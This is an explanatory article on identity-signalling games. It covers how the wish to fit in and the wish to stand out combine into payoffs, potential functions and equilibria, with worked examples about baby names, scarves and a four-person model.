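# Identity signalling as a coordination game: how the wish to fit in and the wish to stand out shape equilibria

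## What an identity-signalling game is

An identity-signalling game is a mathematical model of how people choose to present themselves when each person cares what the people around them are doing. The choice might be a hairstyle, a political label, a favourite band or a child's name. People want to fit in, but they also don't want to be just like everyone else. Expressing both wishes as numbers lets an analyst work out whether a population's choices settle and, if so, on what.

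Parents who like the name Emily may notice that it has become very common and choose Emma, which is similar enough to sound familiar and different enough to stand out a little. Kish (2021) uses this example in *Emily is so 2000*, a Carnegie Mellon University news article, and adds that many other parents may be thinking the same thing. This makes the choice a game, because if they are, Emily declines, Emma rises, and Emma in time becomes the name to avoid. *From Karen to Katie* reports something like this pattern in more than a century of American first names. Names are more likely to become popular after similar names have been popular, but too much popularity hurts adoption.

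### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

Game theory is the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. The people deciding are the players, and what a player chooses is a strategy. In an identity game, a strategy is an expressed identity, which is the visible style, name, label or position by which a person presents themselves. A payoff is a number that scores how well the result of everyone's choices suits a player.

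Once everyone has chosen a strategy, a better reply is a change of strategy that would raise a player's own payoff if nobody else changed theirs. If no player has a better reply, the choices form a pure Nash equilibrium. "Pure" means that each player picks one strategy rather than choosing at random. Players may all dislike an equilibrium, but none of them can raise their own payoff by changing strategy alone.

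Two friends, Al and Bea, each wear a red or a blue scarf. In a coordination game, both gain by matching. Al's payoff comes first in each cell below.

| | Bea wears red | Bea wears blue |
|---|---|---|
| **Al wears red** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Al wears blue** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both friends wearing red is an equilibrium, because if either changed colour alone, that friend's payoff would drop from 1 to 0. Both wearing blue is another equilibrium. In an anti-coordination game the payoffs are reversed, so each friend gets 1 if they wear different colours and 0 if they match.

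| | Bea wears red | Bea wears blue |
|---|---|---|
| **Al wears red** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Al wears blue** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Now the two equilibria are the cells where Al and Bea wear different scarves. They have no conflict of interest in either game, and their only difficulty is coordinating on the same equilibrium.

In an identity-signalling game, each person wants both to fit in and to stand out. If Al only wanted to match Bea, and Bea only wanted to differ from Al, one of them would want to change whatever they chose, so the game would have no pure Nash equilibrium. When each person has both wishes, a compromise is possible, provided there are enough options for two choices to be close without being identical.

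In a simple identity-signalling game, two families who know each other each choose a baby name from Emily, Emma and Wynona. Emily and Emma are similar, while Wynona is unlike either. Each family gets 2 points if the two chosen names are similar but not identical, 1 if they are unlike, and 0 if they are identical.

| | Emily | Emma | Wynona |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Emily** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Emma** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
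| **Wynona** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The only pure equilibria are the two in which one family picks Emily and the other picks Emma. Picking the same name is not a pure equilibrium, and neither is picking names that are as different as possible.

Which pairs of names are equilibria depends on how much the families dislike sharing a name. If they mind an identical name less than a dissimilar one, so that identical names now earn 1 and dissimilar names 0, the Emily and Emma pairs remain equilibria. Two Wynonas also become an equilibrium, because no other name is similar to Wynona and a family that switched would fall from 1 to 0. Two Emilys are still unstable, because either family would do better by switching to Emma. Weakening the wish to be distinct has therefore added an equilibrium with complete conformity.

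Modellers use λ (lambda) for the strength of the wish to stand out, meaning the weight of the distinctiveness payoff relative to the conformity payoff. The notation here follows *Hipsters and the Cool*, by Golman, Bugbee and colleagues, in which players want to resemble everyone around them without being identical to any of them. A player's conformity payoff rises as their expressed identity gets closer to the average of the people they observe, and their distinctiveness payoff rises as fewer of those people share exactly the same identity. The two motives do not simply cancel, because a player can stay close to the average while avoiding the most common identity.

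### Where the idea comes from

The German sociologist Georg Simmel based an account of dress and manners on these two wishes long before they were modelled mathematically. In *Fashion*, Simmel (1904) argues that a fashion requires both a "need of union" and a "need of isolation", and cannot form if either is missing. He illustrates each absence with a historical story, both told as hearsay. In one, Florence around 1390 had no ruling fashion in men's clothing because every man adopted his own style. In the other, the Venetian nobles set no fashion because the law made them all wear black, to stop the lower classes from noticing how few nobles there were. His wider remarks about women and "primitive races" have aged badly, but one of his guesses is close to λ. He suggests that each person probably has a definite ratio between the wish to be an individual and the wish to merge with the group.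 Someone who cannot satisfy one wish in one part of life, he thought, makes up for it in another.

Simmel also explained changing fashions by class. The upper classes adopt a style, the lower classes copy it, and the upper classes drop it for something new. The lower classes want to match the upper classes, who want to differ from them, so this is a different game from one among peers who all want both to fit in and to stand out. Class cannot be the whole explanation, since, as Golman and colleagues point out, groups of equal or lower status also try to set themselves apart.

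The economist Harvey Leibenstein brought the two motives into the theory of demand in 1950. He defined the bandwagon effect as the extra demand for a good that arises because others are consuming it, and the snob effect as the demand lost for the same reason. *Some Anomalies Arising from Bandwagons that Impart Upward Sloping Segments to Market* (Gisser, McClure and colleagues, 2009) quotes a passage in which he says bandwagon buyers want to be fashionable, or to look like "one of the boys". Leibenstein also saw that imitation must have a limit, and he found it in buyers' budgets, since nobody can keep buying more just because others do.

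Gisser and colleagues show that a model of imitation can break down if nothing limits the imitation. Suppose each of n identical consumers would buy f units alone, and buys c more for every unit each other person buys. Each then buys q = f + c(n − 1)q, which gives q = f / (1 − c(n − 1)). With 11 people and c = 0.05, imitation doubles everybody's purchases. With c = 0.2, the formula gives a negative quantity, which is impossible. They were criticising a 1991 model by the economist Gary Becker, in which bandwagons are strong enough to make demand rise with price. In identity games, matching other people's style often costs little, so a budget may not limit imitation, in which case the distinctiveness payoff has to.

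The best-known version in psychology is optimal distinctiveness theory. In *The Social Self*, Brewer (1991) proposed that people have opposing needs for assimilation and differentiation, and that social identity reconciles them. People avoid seeing themselves in terms that are too personal or too inclusive, and define themselves by the distinctive groups they belong to. A punk, for instance, can fit in with other punks while standing out from everyone else. On this theory, the best balance depends on the setting, and the strength of each need depends on culture, upbringing and recent experience.

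This theory and the game with Emily and Emma differ in where distinctiveness comes from. In Brewer's theory, it can come from the group, so a punk can look exactly like the punk beside him as long as the group as a whole stands out. Golman and colleagues deliberately leave out differences between groups, and their players want to be a little different from the same people they want to resemble. A model that uses one idea of distinctiveness is therefore not automatically a test of the other.

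Game theorists added a way to study what happens when everybody acts on the wish to fit in and the wish to stand out at once. They were already familiar with each motive alone. Pure conformity resembles Keynes's "beauty contest", where the aim is to pick whatever everybody else will pick. Pure distinctiveness resembles a congestion game, in which each person tries to avoid a crowded road. The newer question was what happens when the two motives combine, and the answer turned out to depend heavily on who can see whom.

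### What "signalling" covers

Writers on identity use the word "signalling" for at least three activities, and the differences affect the payoffs.

The following sections mainly concern expression among peers. A person chooses a look or a name, others see it, and everyone's payoff depends directly on the pattern of choices. No one has hidden information for others to infer, so many economists would hesitate to call this signalling, and *Hipsters and the Cool* uses the term "identity expression".

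Marking membership of a group is different because observers draw conclusions from it. Berger and Heath (2007), in *Where Consumers Diverge From Others*, argue that a taste gains its meaning when people of the same kind converge on it, and that they abandon it when outsiders take it up. If suburban accountants start riding Harleys, a Harley no longer marks its rider as tough. Berger and Heath contrast this with an individual drive to be unique, which can explain why one person wants rarer things than another, but not why people in general seek rare options in some kinds of goods and not in others. In their pilot study, 51 students chose among options that 65%, 25% and 10% of other students supposedly owned. For a favourite CD, 67% chose the rarest option, compared with 6% for dish soap.

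The two accounts differ on the value of a style that only one person has. Such a style is ideal for being unique among peers but useless for marking a group, since observers can't infer membership from a style that no one else shares.

A game can also model group marking as a choice of group. In *Endogenous Identity in a Social Network* (2024), people first choose a social identity, which comes with a status and a prescribed level of some activity. They then choose how much of the activity to do, under pressure to match both the prescription and the neighbours who share their identity. A person with no such neighbours faces only the pressure to match the prescription. This kind of signalling matters later, when groups use markers to find people they can coordinate with.

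The third activity, and the one economists usually have in mind, is revealing a hidden trait at a cost. Observers cannot see how rich a stranger is, but they can see an expensive watch, and the expense makes the display believable because a poorer person would find the watch harder to afford. Bagwell and Bernheim (1996), in *Veblen Effects in a Theory of Conspicuous Consumption*, work out conditions under which luxury brands that are no better than budget brands sell at higher prices to people who want to advertise wealth. The peer game needs no such expense, since the name Emma costs no more than the name Emily.

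Real choices mix these activities. *Identity Signaling with Social Capital* (2012) describes a model in which what a purchase conveys depends on both its price and the identities people associate with it. An analyst has to decide which activity matters most in a given case before writing down a payoff.

### Who observes whom

The simplest assumption is a well-mixed population, in which everyone observes and responds to everyone else. The alternative is a network, in which each person observes and responds to only certain people, called neighbours. A person's degree is the number of neighbours they have. In a directed network, observation can run one way, as when a fan copies a singer who has never heard of the fan.

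Who observes whom can be drawn as a network, with an arrow from each person to everyone that person observes. If Ann, Ben and Cleo are well mixed, each observes the other two, so the network has six arrows and everyone has degree two. If instead Ann observes only Ben, Ben observes only Cleo, and Cleo observes only Ann, the network has three arrows and everyone has degree one. In this second network, no two people observe each other.

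Ann, Ben and Cleo each wear a red or a blue scarf, and each wants only to differ from the people they observe. In the well-mixed triangle, where all three observe one another, it is an equilibrium for Ann to wear red and for Ben and Cleo to wear blue. Ben matches Cleo, but if he changed to red he would match Ann instead, so he gains nothing by changing.

The same arrangement of scarves does not last in the ring. Ben sees only Cleo, who matches him, so he changes to red. Now Ann matches Ben, so she changes to blue. That makes her match Cleo, who is watching her, so Cleo changes to red. All three scarves have now switched colour, and Ben matches Cleo again. Three more changes bring everyone back to the start. No arrangement lasts, because with two colours and three people in a ring, somebody always matches the person they watch.

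Golman and colleagues use this ring, with both motives in the payoff, to prove that an identity game on a network can lack a pure Nash equilibrium. But in a well-mixed population, their game always settles when players keep switching to better replies, because it has a potential function, a single quantity that rises with every such switch. Names fit this model only loosely, since parents rarely rename a child. Instead, next year's parents respond to this year's names.

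### Conformity and polarisation as outcomes

Conformity also refers to a pattern in which most people in a population express the same identity, or nearly the same one. Polarisation is a pattern in which expressed identities form two or more separate clusters, with few or no people between them. These patterns describe where people end up, but one cannot infer from them the conformity and distinctiveness payoffs, which describe what people want.

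*Social conformity despite individual preferences for distinctiveness* (Smaldino and Epstein, 2015) models people who have fixed needs to be distinct and keep adjusting their positions to meet them. The whole population can still end in complete conformity. People may also come to behave alike without any social motive. Individuals who learn independently can look as if they were following the group, a problem that *The illusion of conformity* addresses. In his line-judging experiments, the psychologist Solomon Asch could attribute wrong answers to the group because he knew that people answering alone were wrong less than 1% of the time. When actors all gave the same wrong answer, more than a third went along.

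Some researchers use a definition of conformity that falls between motive and pattern. *Frequency of Behavior Witnessed and Conformity in an Everyday Social Context* defines conformity as any positive relation between how common a behaviour is and how likely an individual is to perform it, and anti-conformity as any negative one. Researchers can measure this relation without knowing the reason for it. A person may choose a crowded restaurant to be accepted, or because a crowded restaurant is probably a good one.

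Polarisation also does not show that members of separate camps want to be far apart. *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* describes simulated people who like to express what they really think but dislike looking extreme among their neighbours. They can satisfy both preferences by choosing neighbours who already agree with them, and the population can polarise as a result, even though nobody in the model benefits from being far from the other side.

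## Writing the payoffs and testing them for a potential function

Since motives and outcomes can come apart, an analyst has to write the motives down exactly before working out where they lead. Golman and colleagues give each person i in a well-mixed population of N people this payoff:

u_i = −‖x_i − x̄‖² − λn_i

Here x_i is person i's expressed identity, a whole number or a list of whole numbers, and x̄ is the average identity of the whole population, including i. The bars denote straight-line distance, and n_i is the number of other people who express the same identity as i. Both terms can only lower the payoff, so its maximum is 0, which a person gets when their identity is exactly the average and no one else expresses it.

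Suppose Ann and Ben both choose 1, Cleo chooses 4, and λ is 1.5. The average is 2. Ann is 1 away from the average and shares her identity with Ben, so her payoff is −1 − 1.5 = −2.5. Cleo is unique but 2 away from the average, and the distance is squared, so her payoff is −4.

### Why the payoff has this form

The conformity term uses an average, so it only makes sense for identities that can be averaged. Colours can be averaged because each can be written as three numbers between 0 and 255, for the amounts of red, green and blue. Golman and colleagues use a language model to turn each name into a list of numbers. Labels with no natural order or distance, such as football clubs, would need a different conformity term.

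Wanting to be near the others' average leads to the same choices as wanting to be near the others themselves, as long as distances are squared, so that large gaps count for much more than small ones. This is because a person's average squared distance from the others equals their squared distance from the others' average, plus the spread among the others, which the person can't change. The conformity term can therefore pull people towards a position nobody holds. If half the population is at 0 and the other half at 10, it pulls everyone towards 5. If people cared about plain distance from each other person instead, the pull would be towards the median.

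Because x̄ includes the person's own choice, anyone who moves away from the others also shifts the average part of the way. If m is the average of everyone else, then x_i − x̄ = ((N − 1)/N)(x_i − m). With four people, the penalty for being one step away from three identical others is (3/4)² = 0.5625. With 100 people, the penalty for the same step is about 0.98, so the effect matters mostly in small examples.

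The distinctiveness term counts only exact matches. Two shirts with red values of 200 and 201 are as distinct as a red shirt and a green one, even if nobody could tell the first two apart. The size of one step therefore matters, and it should be roughly the smallest difference that people notice. If steps were half as large, a person could escape a match with a quarter of the distance penalty. If there were no smallest step, someone sharing the most central identity might have no best choice, because any small move would be worse than one half as long.

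The term also uses the number of matches rather than their share of the population. In a population of 101, a person who shares an identity with 10% of the others loses 10λ. In a population of 1,001, the loss at the same share is 100λ, while the penalty for being a given distance from the average hardly changes. The same λ therefore means a much stronger wish to stand out in a larger population. An analyst comparing populations of different sizes may want to divide n_i by N − 1, which in a well-mixed population is equivalent to using a smaller λ.

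An identity can have one trait or several. In a 2019 version of their model, Golman and colleagues treated the whole identity as one trait, so two people matched only if all their numbers were the same. The later version allows several traits and sets n_i to the average number of matches per trait. If Ann and Ben wear the same shirt but different trousers, they count as half a match in the later version and no match in the earlier one. With several traits, a person can fit in on one and stand out on another. The examples below use one trait described by one number.

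### What a potential function does

After writing the payoffs, the next step is to determine whether people who keep switching to better replies will ever stop. Checking every possible sequence of switches is impractical for all but the smallest populations, but a potential function makes it unnecessary.

A potential function, written Φ (phi), assigns one number to each complete set of choices. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley set out the theory in *Potential Games* (1996). Suppose that person i changes strategy and nobody else does. Φ is an exact potential if, for every such change by every person,

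change in Φ = change in u_i

It is a weighted potential if

change in Φ = w_i × change in u_i

where w_i is a positive number that may differ between people but stays fixed for each of them. An exact potential is the special case in which every weight is 1.

In the scarf games in the previous section, Al and Bea get the same payoff as each other in every cell, so their shared payoff is an exact potential. A game can also have an exact potential when the players' payoffs differ. As Sandholm (2009) explains in *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games*, a game has one whenever each player's payoff is the sum of a part common to everyone and a part that depends only on what the others do. The second part affects how much a player gets, but not which strategy is best for that player.

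If a finite game has an exact or weighted potential Φ, any sequence of better replies ends at a pure Nash equilibrium. Each better reply raises the mover's payoff and therefore Φ, so the players can never return to a set of choices they have left. There are finitely many sets of choices, so the switching must stop, and it can only stop where nobody has a better reply. A pure equilibrium must also exist, because nobody can have a better reply where Φ is highest.

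Golman and colleagues assume that one person at a time considers a switch and makes it only if it raises their payoff. They also assume that the expected wait before a person considers any given best reply is finite. Without the second assumption, people might never consider a switch that would raise their payoff, and the population could stay forever at a set of choices that is not an equilibrium.

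### The four-step test

Monderer and Shapley also gave a test for whether an exact potential exists. Two players take turns switching strategies while everyone else's strategies stay fixed. The first player switches, then the second does, then the first switches back, and then the second switches back. These four moves form a closed path. The game has an exact potential if and only if the movers' payoff changes sum to zero around every such path.

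If a game has an exact potential Φ, each mover's gain equals the change in Φ. Φ has the same value at the start and end of a closed path, so the gains along it sum to zero. Conversely, if a game passes the test, one can build Φ by giving it any value at one set of choices and adding the mover's gain at each step away from there. The test guarantees that different routes to the same set of choices give the same total. The starting value is arbitrary, so a potential is unique only up to an added constant.

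Suppose Al wants to wear the same colour scarf as Bea, Bea wants to wear a different colour from Al, and each gets 1 for success and 0 for failure. Al starts in blue and Bea in red. Al switches to red, Bea to blue, Al back to blue, and Bea back to red. Each switch raises the switcher's payoff by 1, so the gains sum to 4, but both end up in the colours they started in. A potential function would have to rise with every switch and still return to its starting value, which is impossible. Giving the players' gains different positive weights doesn't change this.

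A game that fails the exact test may still have a weighted potential, so an analyst should check for one. Suppose both friends want to match, but a match is worth 2 to Al and 1 to Bea. Starting from two red scarves, the gains around the path are −2, 1, −2 and 1. They sum to −2, so the game has no exact potential. If Al's gains get a weight of one half, however, the sum on this path is zero, and the game has a weighted potential.

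The test is practical for small games or when a computer does the checking. Even with four people and four identities, there are 3,456 closed paths to check, ignoring direction and starting point. For the identity game, it is easier to find the potential directly by considering the two motives separately.

### Conformity alone

If λ is 0, people care only about being close to the average. Golman and colleagues compare this to the beauty contest that John Maynard Keynes used to describe investors. In the newspaper competition quoted in Chicago Booth's *Keynes's 'Beauty Contest'*, entrants choose the six prettiest faces from 100 photographs, and the winner is the one whose choices come closest to the entrants' average preferences. The comparison is somewhat loose because Keynes's entrants have to guess what average opinion will expect average opinion to be, whereas people in the identity game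 see the current average and react to it.

To find the potential, let S be the total squared distance of everyone from the population average:

S = Σ‖x_j − x̄‖²

Separating person i from the rest gives

S = (spread of the others around m) + ((N − 1)/N)‖x_i − m‖²

where m is again the average of the others. When i moves, the first part stays the same. So S changes by (N − 1)/N times the change in ‖x_i − m‖². Person i's conformity payoff is −((N − 1)/N)²‖x_i − m‖², which has one more factor of (N − 1)/N. Multiplying S by −(N − 1)/N therefore gives a function that changes by exactly the mover's gain:

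Φ_conformity = −((N − 1)/N)Σ‖x_j − x̄‖²

The extra factor is needed because anyone who moves shifts the average for everybody. If one of four identical people moves one step away, S rises by 0.75. The mover's own penalty is 0.5625, and the other three bear the rest. Multiplying by 3/4 removes their share.

This potential reaches its maximum of 0 when everyone has the same identity, whichever identity that is.

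### Distinctiveness alone

If people care only about avoiding matches, the identity game is a congestion game, in which the payoff from each option depends only on how many people choose it. The options here are identities, and if k people express the same one, each has k − 1 matches and loses λ(k − 1). Rosenthal (1973) introduced this class of games in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria* and proved that every game in it has at least one pure equilibrium.

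Rosenthal's potential comes from imagining that people arrive one after another. The first person to adopt an identity pays nothing, the second pays λ, the third pays 2λ, and so on. For an identity with k people, the sum is λk(k − 1)/2, which is λ times the number of pairs of people who share it. Anyone who leaves can be treated as the last to have arrived, and anyone who joins becomes the last, so the total changes by exactly the mover's change in cost. With a minus sign to turn costs into payoffs,

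Φ_distinctiveness = −λ × (number of matching pairs)

The same construction works even if the penalty for sharing isn't proportional to the number of matches, as long as it depends only on that number and is the same for everyone. For example, the tenth match might lower the payoff much more than the first. The potential still includes the sum of the penalties that successive arrivals incur as they join.

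### Both motives together

Gains from the two motives add up, so their exact potentials do too:

Φ = −((N − 1)/N)Σ‖x_i − x̄‖² − λ × (number of matching pairs)

Golman and colleagues state this function, in different notation, as a lemma in their supplement. They write the second term as half of λ times the sum of everybody's n_i. That sum counts each matching pair twice, once for each member, so half of it is the number of matching pairs. The printed formula has a plus sign in front of this term, but their proof shows that the minus sign at the beginning applies to both terms. The lemma also covers several traits, using the average number of matching pairs per trait.

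Their proof of the conformity part is longer than the one above. They work out separately how a move changes the mover's own term in the sum and how it changes everyone else's terms, then show that the two changes add up to the mover's gain. The lemma implies the theorem that, in a well-mixed population with this payoff, any better-reply process of the kind described earlier converges to a pure Nash equilibrium.

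### Four people and three moves

Let Ann, Ben, Cleo and Dan each choose a whole number from 0 to 3, with λ = 1.5. All four begin at 0. There are six matching pairs and no spread, so Φ = −1.5 × 6 = −9.

| Move | Choices afterwards (Ann, Ben, Cleo, Dan) | Mover's payoff before | Mover's payoff after | Gain | Φ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0, 0, 0) | | | | −9 |
| Ann, 0 to 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | −4.5 | −0.5625 | 3.9375 | −5.0625 |
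| Ben, 0 to 1 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | −3.0625 | −1.75 | 1.3125 | −3.75 |
| Cleo, 0 to 2 | (1, 1, 2, 0) | −1.75 | −1 | 0.75 | −3 |

Each rise in Φ equals the mover's gain. The last row can be checked by hand. After Cleo's move, the average is 1, and the squared distances from it are 0, 0, 1 and 1. These sum to 2, and three quarters of 2 is 1.5. Ann and Ben are the only pair that still matches, which subtracts another 1.5, so Φ = −1.5 − 1.5 = −3.

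The switching stops here. Ann and Ben each have a payoff of −1.5 and could get at most −2.0625 by moving. Cleo and Dan each have −1 and would also lose by moving. Since only the pattern of choices matters, not who makes them, we can write the result as (2, 1, 1, 0).

Ben's move was a better reply but not his best one. From (1, 0, 0, 0) he could have moved to 2, for a payoff of −1.5625 instead of −1.75, and Φ would have been −3.5625. If Cleo had then moved to 1, the choices would have been (1, 2, 1, 0), with Φ again at −3. This is the same pattern as before, except that Ben is the one at 2. The theorem covers both routes because it requires only that each move be an improvement.

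The example also illustrates the four-step test. Ann moves from 0 to 1 and gains 3.9375, then Ben does the same and gains 1.3125. Ann then moves back and loses 1.3125, and Ben moves back and loses 3.9375. The four changes sum to zero, as they must.

### What the theorem does not guarantee

The example has more than one equilibrium. The pattern can be shifted to (2, 2, 3, 1), and the four people can trade places within it. Which equilibrium they reach depends on who moves first and where they go. Golman and colleagues note that larger populations have more than one equilibrium even if we treat equilibria that differ only by such shifts and exchanges as the same.

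Φ does not measure how well people are doing. It counts each matching pair once, whereas the sum of everyone's payoffs counts it twice, because both members dislike the match. With λ raised to 2 in the four-person game, the choices (1, 1, 2, 0) are still an equilibrium, and the payoffs sum to −6. If the four people spread out to (0, 1, 2, 3), the sum would be −5, but they would not stay there, because the person at 3 can raise their payoff from −2.25 to −2 by moving to 1. That move lowers the payoff of the person already at 1 by 1.75. The person at 0 gains and the person at 2 loses, and the group's total falls by 1.

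A finite number of moves can still be very large. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) describes potential games in which players who always switch to their best reply can take a long time to settle. This is less of a concern in the four-person game with λ = 1.5, where every gain is a multiple of 3/16 and Φ can never exceed −3, so play starting from Φ = −9 can include at most 32 better replies. Larger populations also seem to settle fast. Golman and colleagues simulated well-mixed populations of 100 people, and all 90 trials converged within 2,000 time steps, even though 100 people with 100 identities to choose from have 10²⁰⁰ possible sets of choices.

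The potential function requires everyone to put the same weight, λ, on standing out, an assumption Simmel would have doubted. If Ann's weight is λ_A and Ben's is λ_B, their gains around the closed path between 0 and 1 described above sum to 2(λ_A − λ_B), so the test for an exact potential fails whenever the weights differ.

Fixed weights can't repair this when people have four or more identities to choose from. They would work for distinctiveness alone, where dividing each person's gains by their own λ puts everyone on the same scale. But the conformity gains are already on the same scale, and dividing them by λ would undo that. In the extreme case there may be no equilibrium. Suppose the only two people are Ann, with λ = 0, and Ben, with λ = 1. Ann always wants to match Ben, and Ben always wants to be one step away from Ann, so they chase each other as Al and Bea did, even though this population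 is well mixed and has no network. Populations with modest differences in λ may still settle, but the potential above can't be used to prove it.

Φ tracks the gain from one person's move while everyone else stays put, so it doesn't guarantee convergence when people move at the same time. If all four people start again at 0 with λ = 1.5 and choose their best replies at once, each expects to gain 3.9375 by moving to 1. But because they all move there, each still has three matches and nobody gains anything. Now 0 and 2 are equally good replies for each of them. If everyone picks 0, they are back at the start. If they split evenly, the average stays at 1, which is now empty, so they all return to it. However they break the ties, they never reach an equilibrium.

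*Resource Allocation Game on Social Networks* (2018) gives a five-player example of this failure and remarks that such cycles are well known even in potential games. It is less clear how common they are. Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025) studied this in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, drawing the values of the potential at random. They proved that with two players and enough strategies, simultaneous best replies very probably end in a cycle of length two. The players alternate between two sets of choices, and either player could produce an equilibrium by keeping the same choice for one round. With three or more players, their simulations usually reached an equilibrium.

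That second finding gives little reassurance about identity games. People with the same identity face the same situation and have the same best replies, so they tend to move together, whereas players in a random game have no particular reason to make matching moves. Moving together is what keeps the four friends from settling.

Golman and colleagues consider their theorem's prediction clearly unrealistic, since real fashions keep changing, and they take this as a reason to put the game on a network. Simultaneous moves weaken that inference a little, because they produce endless change even in a well-mixed population. Parents choosing baby names, for instance, are closer to moving at once than to taking turns. But the cycle can break down if each person has some chance of staying put in any given round. Eventually there will be a run of rounds in which only one person moves at a time, and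 if the run is long enough, Φ rises until the population reaches an equilibrium and stays there.

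## Finding the equilibria when everyone observes everyone

Because the identity game has a potential function, a well-mixed population whose members keep making better replies will reach an equilibrium. An analyst can find the equilibria for four people by comparing everyone's alternatives, but for a hundred it is easier to use the fact that everyone must be doing about equally well in equilibrium.

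### Four people

In the earlier example with λ = 1.5, the switching stopped at (0, 1, 1, 2), with Dan at 0, Ann and Ben at 1, and Cleo at 2. The table gives each person's payoff from every possible choice if the other three keep theirs, with the current choice in bold.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dan** | **−1** | −3.0625 | −1.75 | −1.5625 |
| **Ann or Ben** | −2.0625 | **−1.5** | −2.0625 | −2.25 |
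| **Cleo** | −1.75 | −3.0625 | **−1** | −3.0625 |

If Dan moved to 3, for instance, the average would rise from 1 to 1.75. He would match nobody and be 1.25 away from the average, and 1.25² is 1.5625. Every alternative in the table is worse than the current choice, so this is a strict equilibrium, meaning that anyone who moved would be worse off. In an equilibrium that isn't strict, some people could move without gaining or losing.

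Repeating the comparisons for other values of λ gives the whole range of outcomes for four people.

| λ | Equilibrium, apart from shifts and exchanges of place |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1875 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| 0.1875 to 0.75 | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| 0.75 to 2.25 | (0, 1, 1, 2) |
| Above 2.25 | (0, 1, 2, 3) |

At each boundary value, the patterns on either side are both equilibria. A weak wish to stand out has no visible effect, because moving one step away from three identical friends lowers a player's payoff by 0.5625, while no longer matching them raises it by only 3λ. As λ rises, the group spreads out one identity at a time.

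### The shape of a large population

In a large population, we can ignore the small effect of one person's move on the average. If k people share an identity at distance s from the average, each of them has a payoff of −s² − λ(k − 1). In equilibrium, this must be about the same at every occupied identity, or people would leave the worse ones for the better ones. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for k gives

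k(s) = (R² − s²)/λ

where R² stands for the constants collected together. The crowd is therefore a parabola, highest at the average and falling to zero at distance R on either side. Sandholm (2009), in *Large Population Potential Games*, explains why a potential function leads to the same place: the equilibria of such games satisfy the standard first-order conditions for maximising the potential.

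The size of the population determines R. The area under the parabola is 4R³/(3λ), and it must equal N, so

R = (3λN/4)^(1/3)

For N = 100 and λ = 1.5, R is about 4.8. The formula gives fractional numbers of people, so the table shows its results next to an equilibrium in whole numbers.

| Position relative to the centre | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
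| **Formula** | 4.9 | 9.5 | 12.9 | 14.9 | 15.5 | 14.9 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 4.9 |
| **Whole-number equilibrium** | 5 | 9 | 13 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 13 | 10 | 5 |

The second row is an exact equilibrium but not a strict one, because the ten people at 3 would do equally well at −3. Everyone else would do worse with any move.

Golman and colleagues published an equilibrium for the same N and λ, on a scale from 0 to 15. They describe a roughly symmetric distribution with a single peak near the mean, and they attribute small departures from symmetry to the fact that people come in whole numbers. The parabola fits this description and also predicts that people will use nine or ten of the sixteen identities, depending on whether the average falls on an identity or between two.

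The approximation is good even for four people, where it gives 1.8 at the centre and 1.15 on each side, compared with the true values of 2 and 1.

Because of the cube root, diversity grows slowly. Eight times as many people use only twice as many identities, and the most popular identity has four times as many followers. An eightfold increase in λ also doubles the width, but it halves the peak. If people care instead about the share who match them, the width no longer grows with the population. The model therefore predicts more variety in big societies than in small ones only if people mind the number of others like them rather than the proportion, and it can't be used to determine which they mind.

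### Why no gap can last

The parabola has no gaps, but it is only an approximation. A separate argument proves that, for any number of people, no equilibrium on a one-dimensional scale has an empty identity between two occupied ones.

Suppose identity v is empty, a is the nearest occupied identity below it, and b is the nearest above. Ann is at a and Ben is at b. Ann would match nobody at v, so she gains by moving there if v is closer than a to the average of everyone else. She will stay only if that average is no higher than the midpoint between a and v. Likewise, Ben will stay only if the average of everyone except him is no lower than the midpoint between v and b. Ann's average is higher than Ben's, because the two cover the same people except that hers includes Ben, who is at b, and his includes Ann, who is at a. Both would stay only if Ben's average were higher than Ann's, so at least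 one of them must want to move to v.

The argument also works when there are people at v, as long as there are fewer than at a and fewer than at b. Whoever moves to v then gets closer to the average and has no more matches than before. So an equilibrium can't be polarised, in the sense of having two clusters with fewer people between them.

The proof doesn't require everyone to have the same λ. When λ differs between people, the potential function fails and there may be no equilibrium, but any equilibrium that exists has no gaps. The proof also doesn't require squared distances, only that people prefer to be closer to the average of the others.

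In this game, a strong wish to stand out draws people out of two separate camps rather than keeping the camps apart, because the positions between them are empty as well as closer to the average. Suppose 50 people are at 0 and 50 are at 10, with λ = 1.5. Someone at 0 has a payoff of −25 − 73.5 = −98.5, and moving to 1 would raise it to about −16.1. Of the gain of 82.4, only 8.9 comes from being closer to the average, and the other 73.5 comes from no longer sharing a position with 49 others.

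Similar shapes appear in mathematical models of swarms, where attraction pulls a smooth density of individuals together and crowding pushes it apart. Burger, Di Francesco and Franek (2011), in *Stationary states of quadratic diffusion equations with long-range attraction*, proved that the resting states of one such model on a line are symmetric, with a single peak and a limited width, and that for a given population size they differ only in position. Attraction in their model fades with distance, so the swarm holds together only if crowding is weak enough relative to the total attraction. In the identity game the pull grows with distance, so a higher λ widens the crowd but can't scatter it.

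The range of the attraction makes a large difference. In *Stationary states of aggregation-diffusion equations with compactly supported attraction kernels*, Anguelov and Bright (2024) studied attraction that stops at a fixed distance. Separate clumps can then rest side by side, each thinning out from its centre. They proved that if the crowding penalty rises more than proportionally with density, the clumps must be at least that distance apart, so that neither attracts the other. An identity game in which people ignored anyone too unlike themselves might therefore have lasting camps even in a well-mixed population. Lasting camps can also arise when a network limits who observes whom, as a later section discusses.

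### Where the crowd sits

Payoffs depend only on distances and matches, so they don't change if everyone moves one step in the same direction. Any shifted copy of an equilibrium is therefore also an equilibrium, as long as it fits on the scale. Four people with λ = 1.5 and a scale from 0 to 3 have 24 equilibria, because the pattern can be centred on 1 or 2 and there are 12 ways to assign four people to it. The nine-identity pattern for 100 people fits on a scale from 0 to 15 in eight positions, and the number of ways to assign people to it is enormous.

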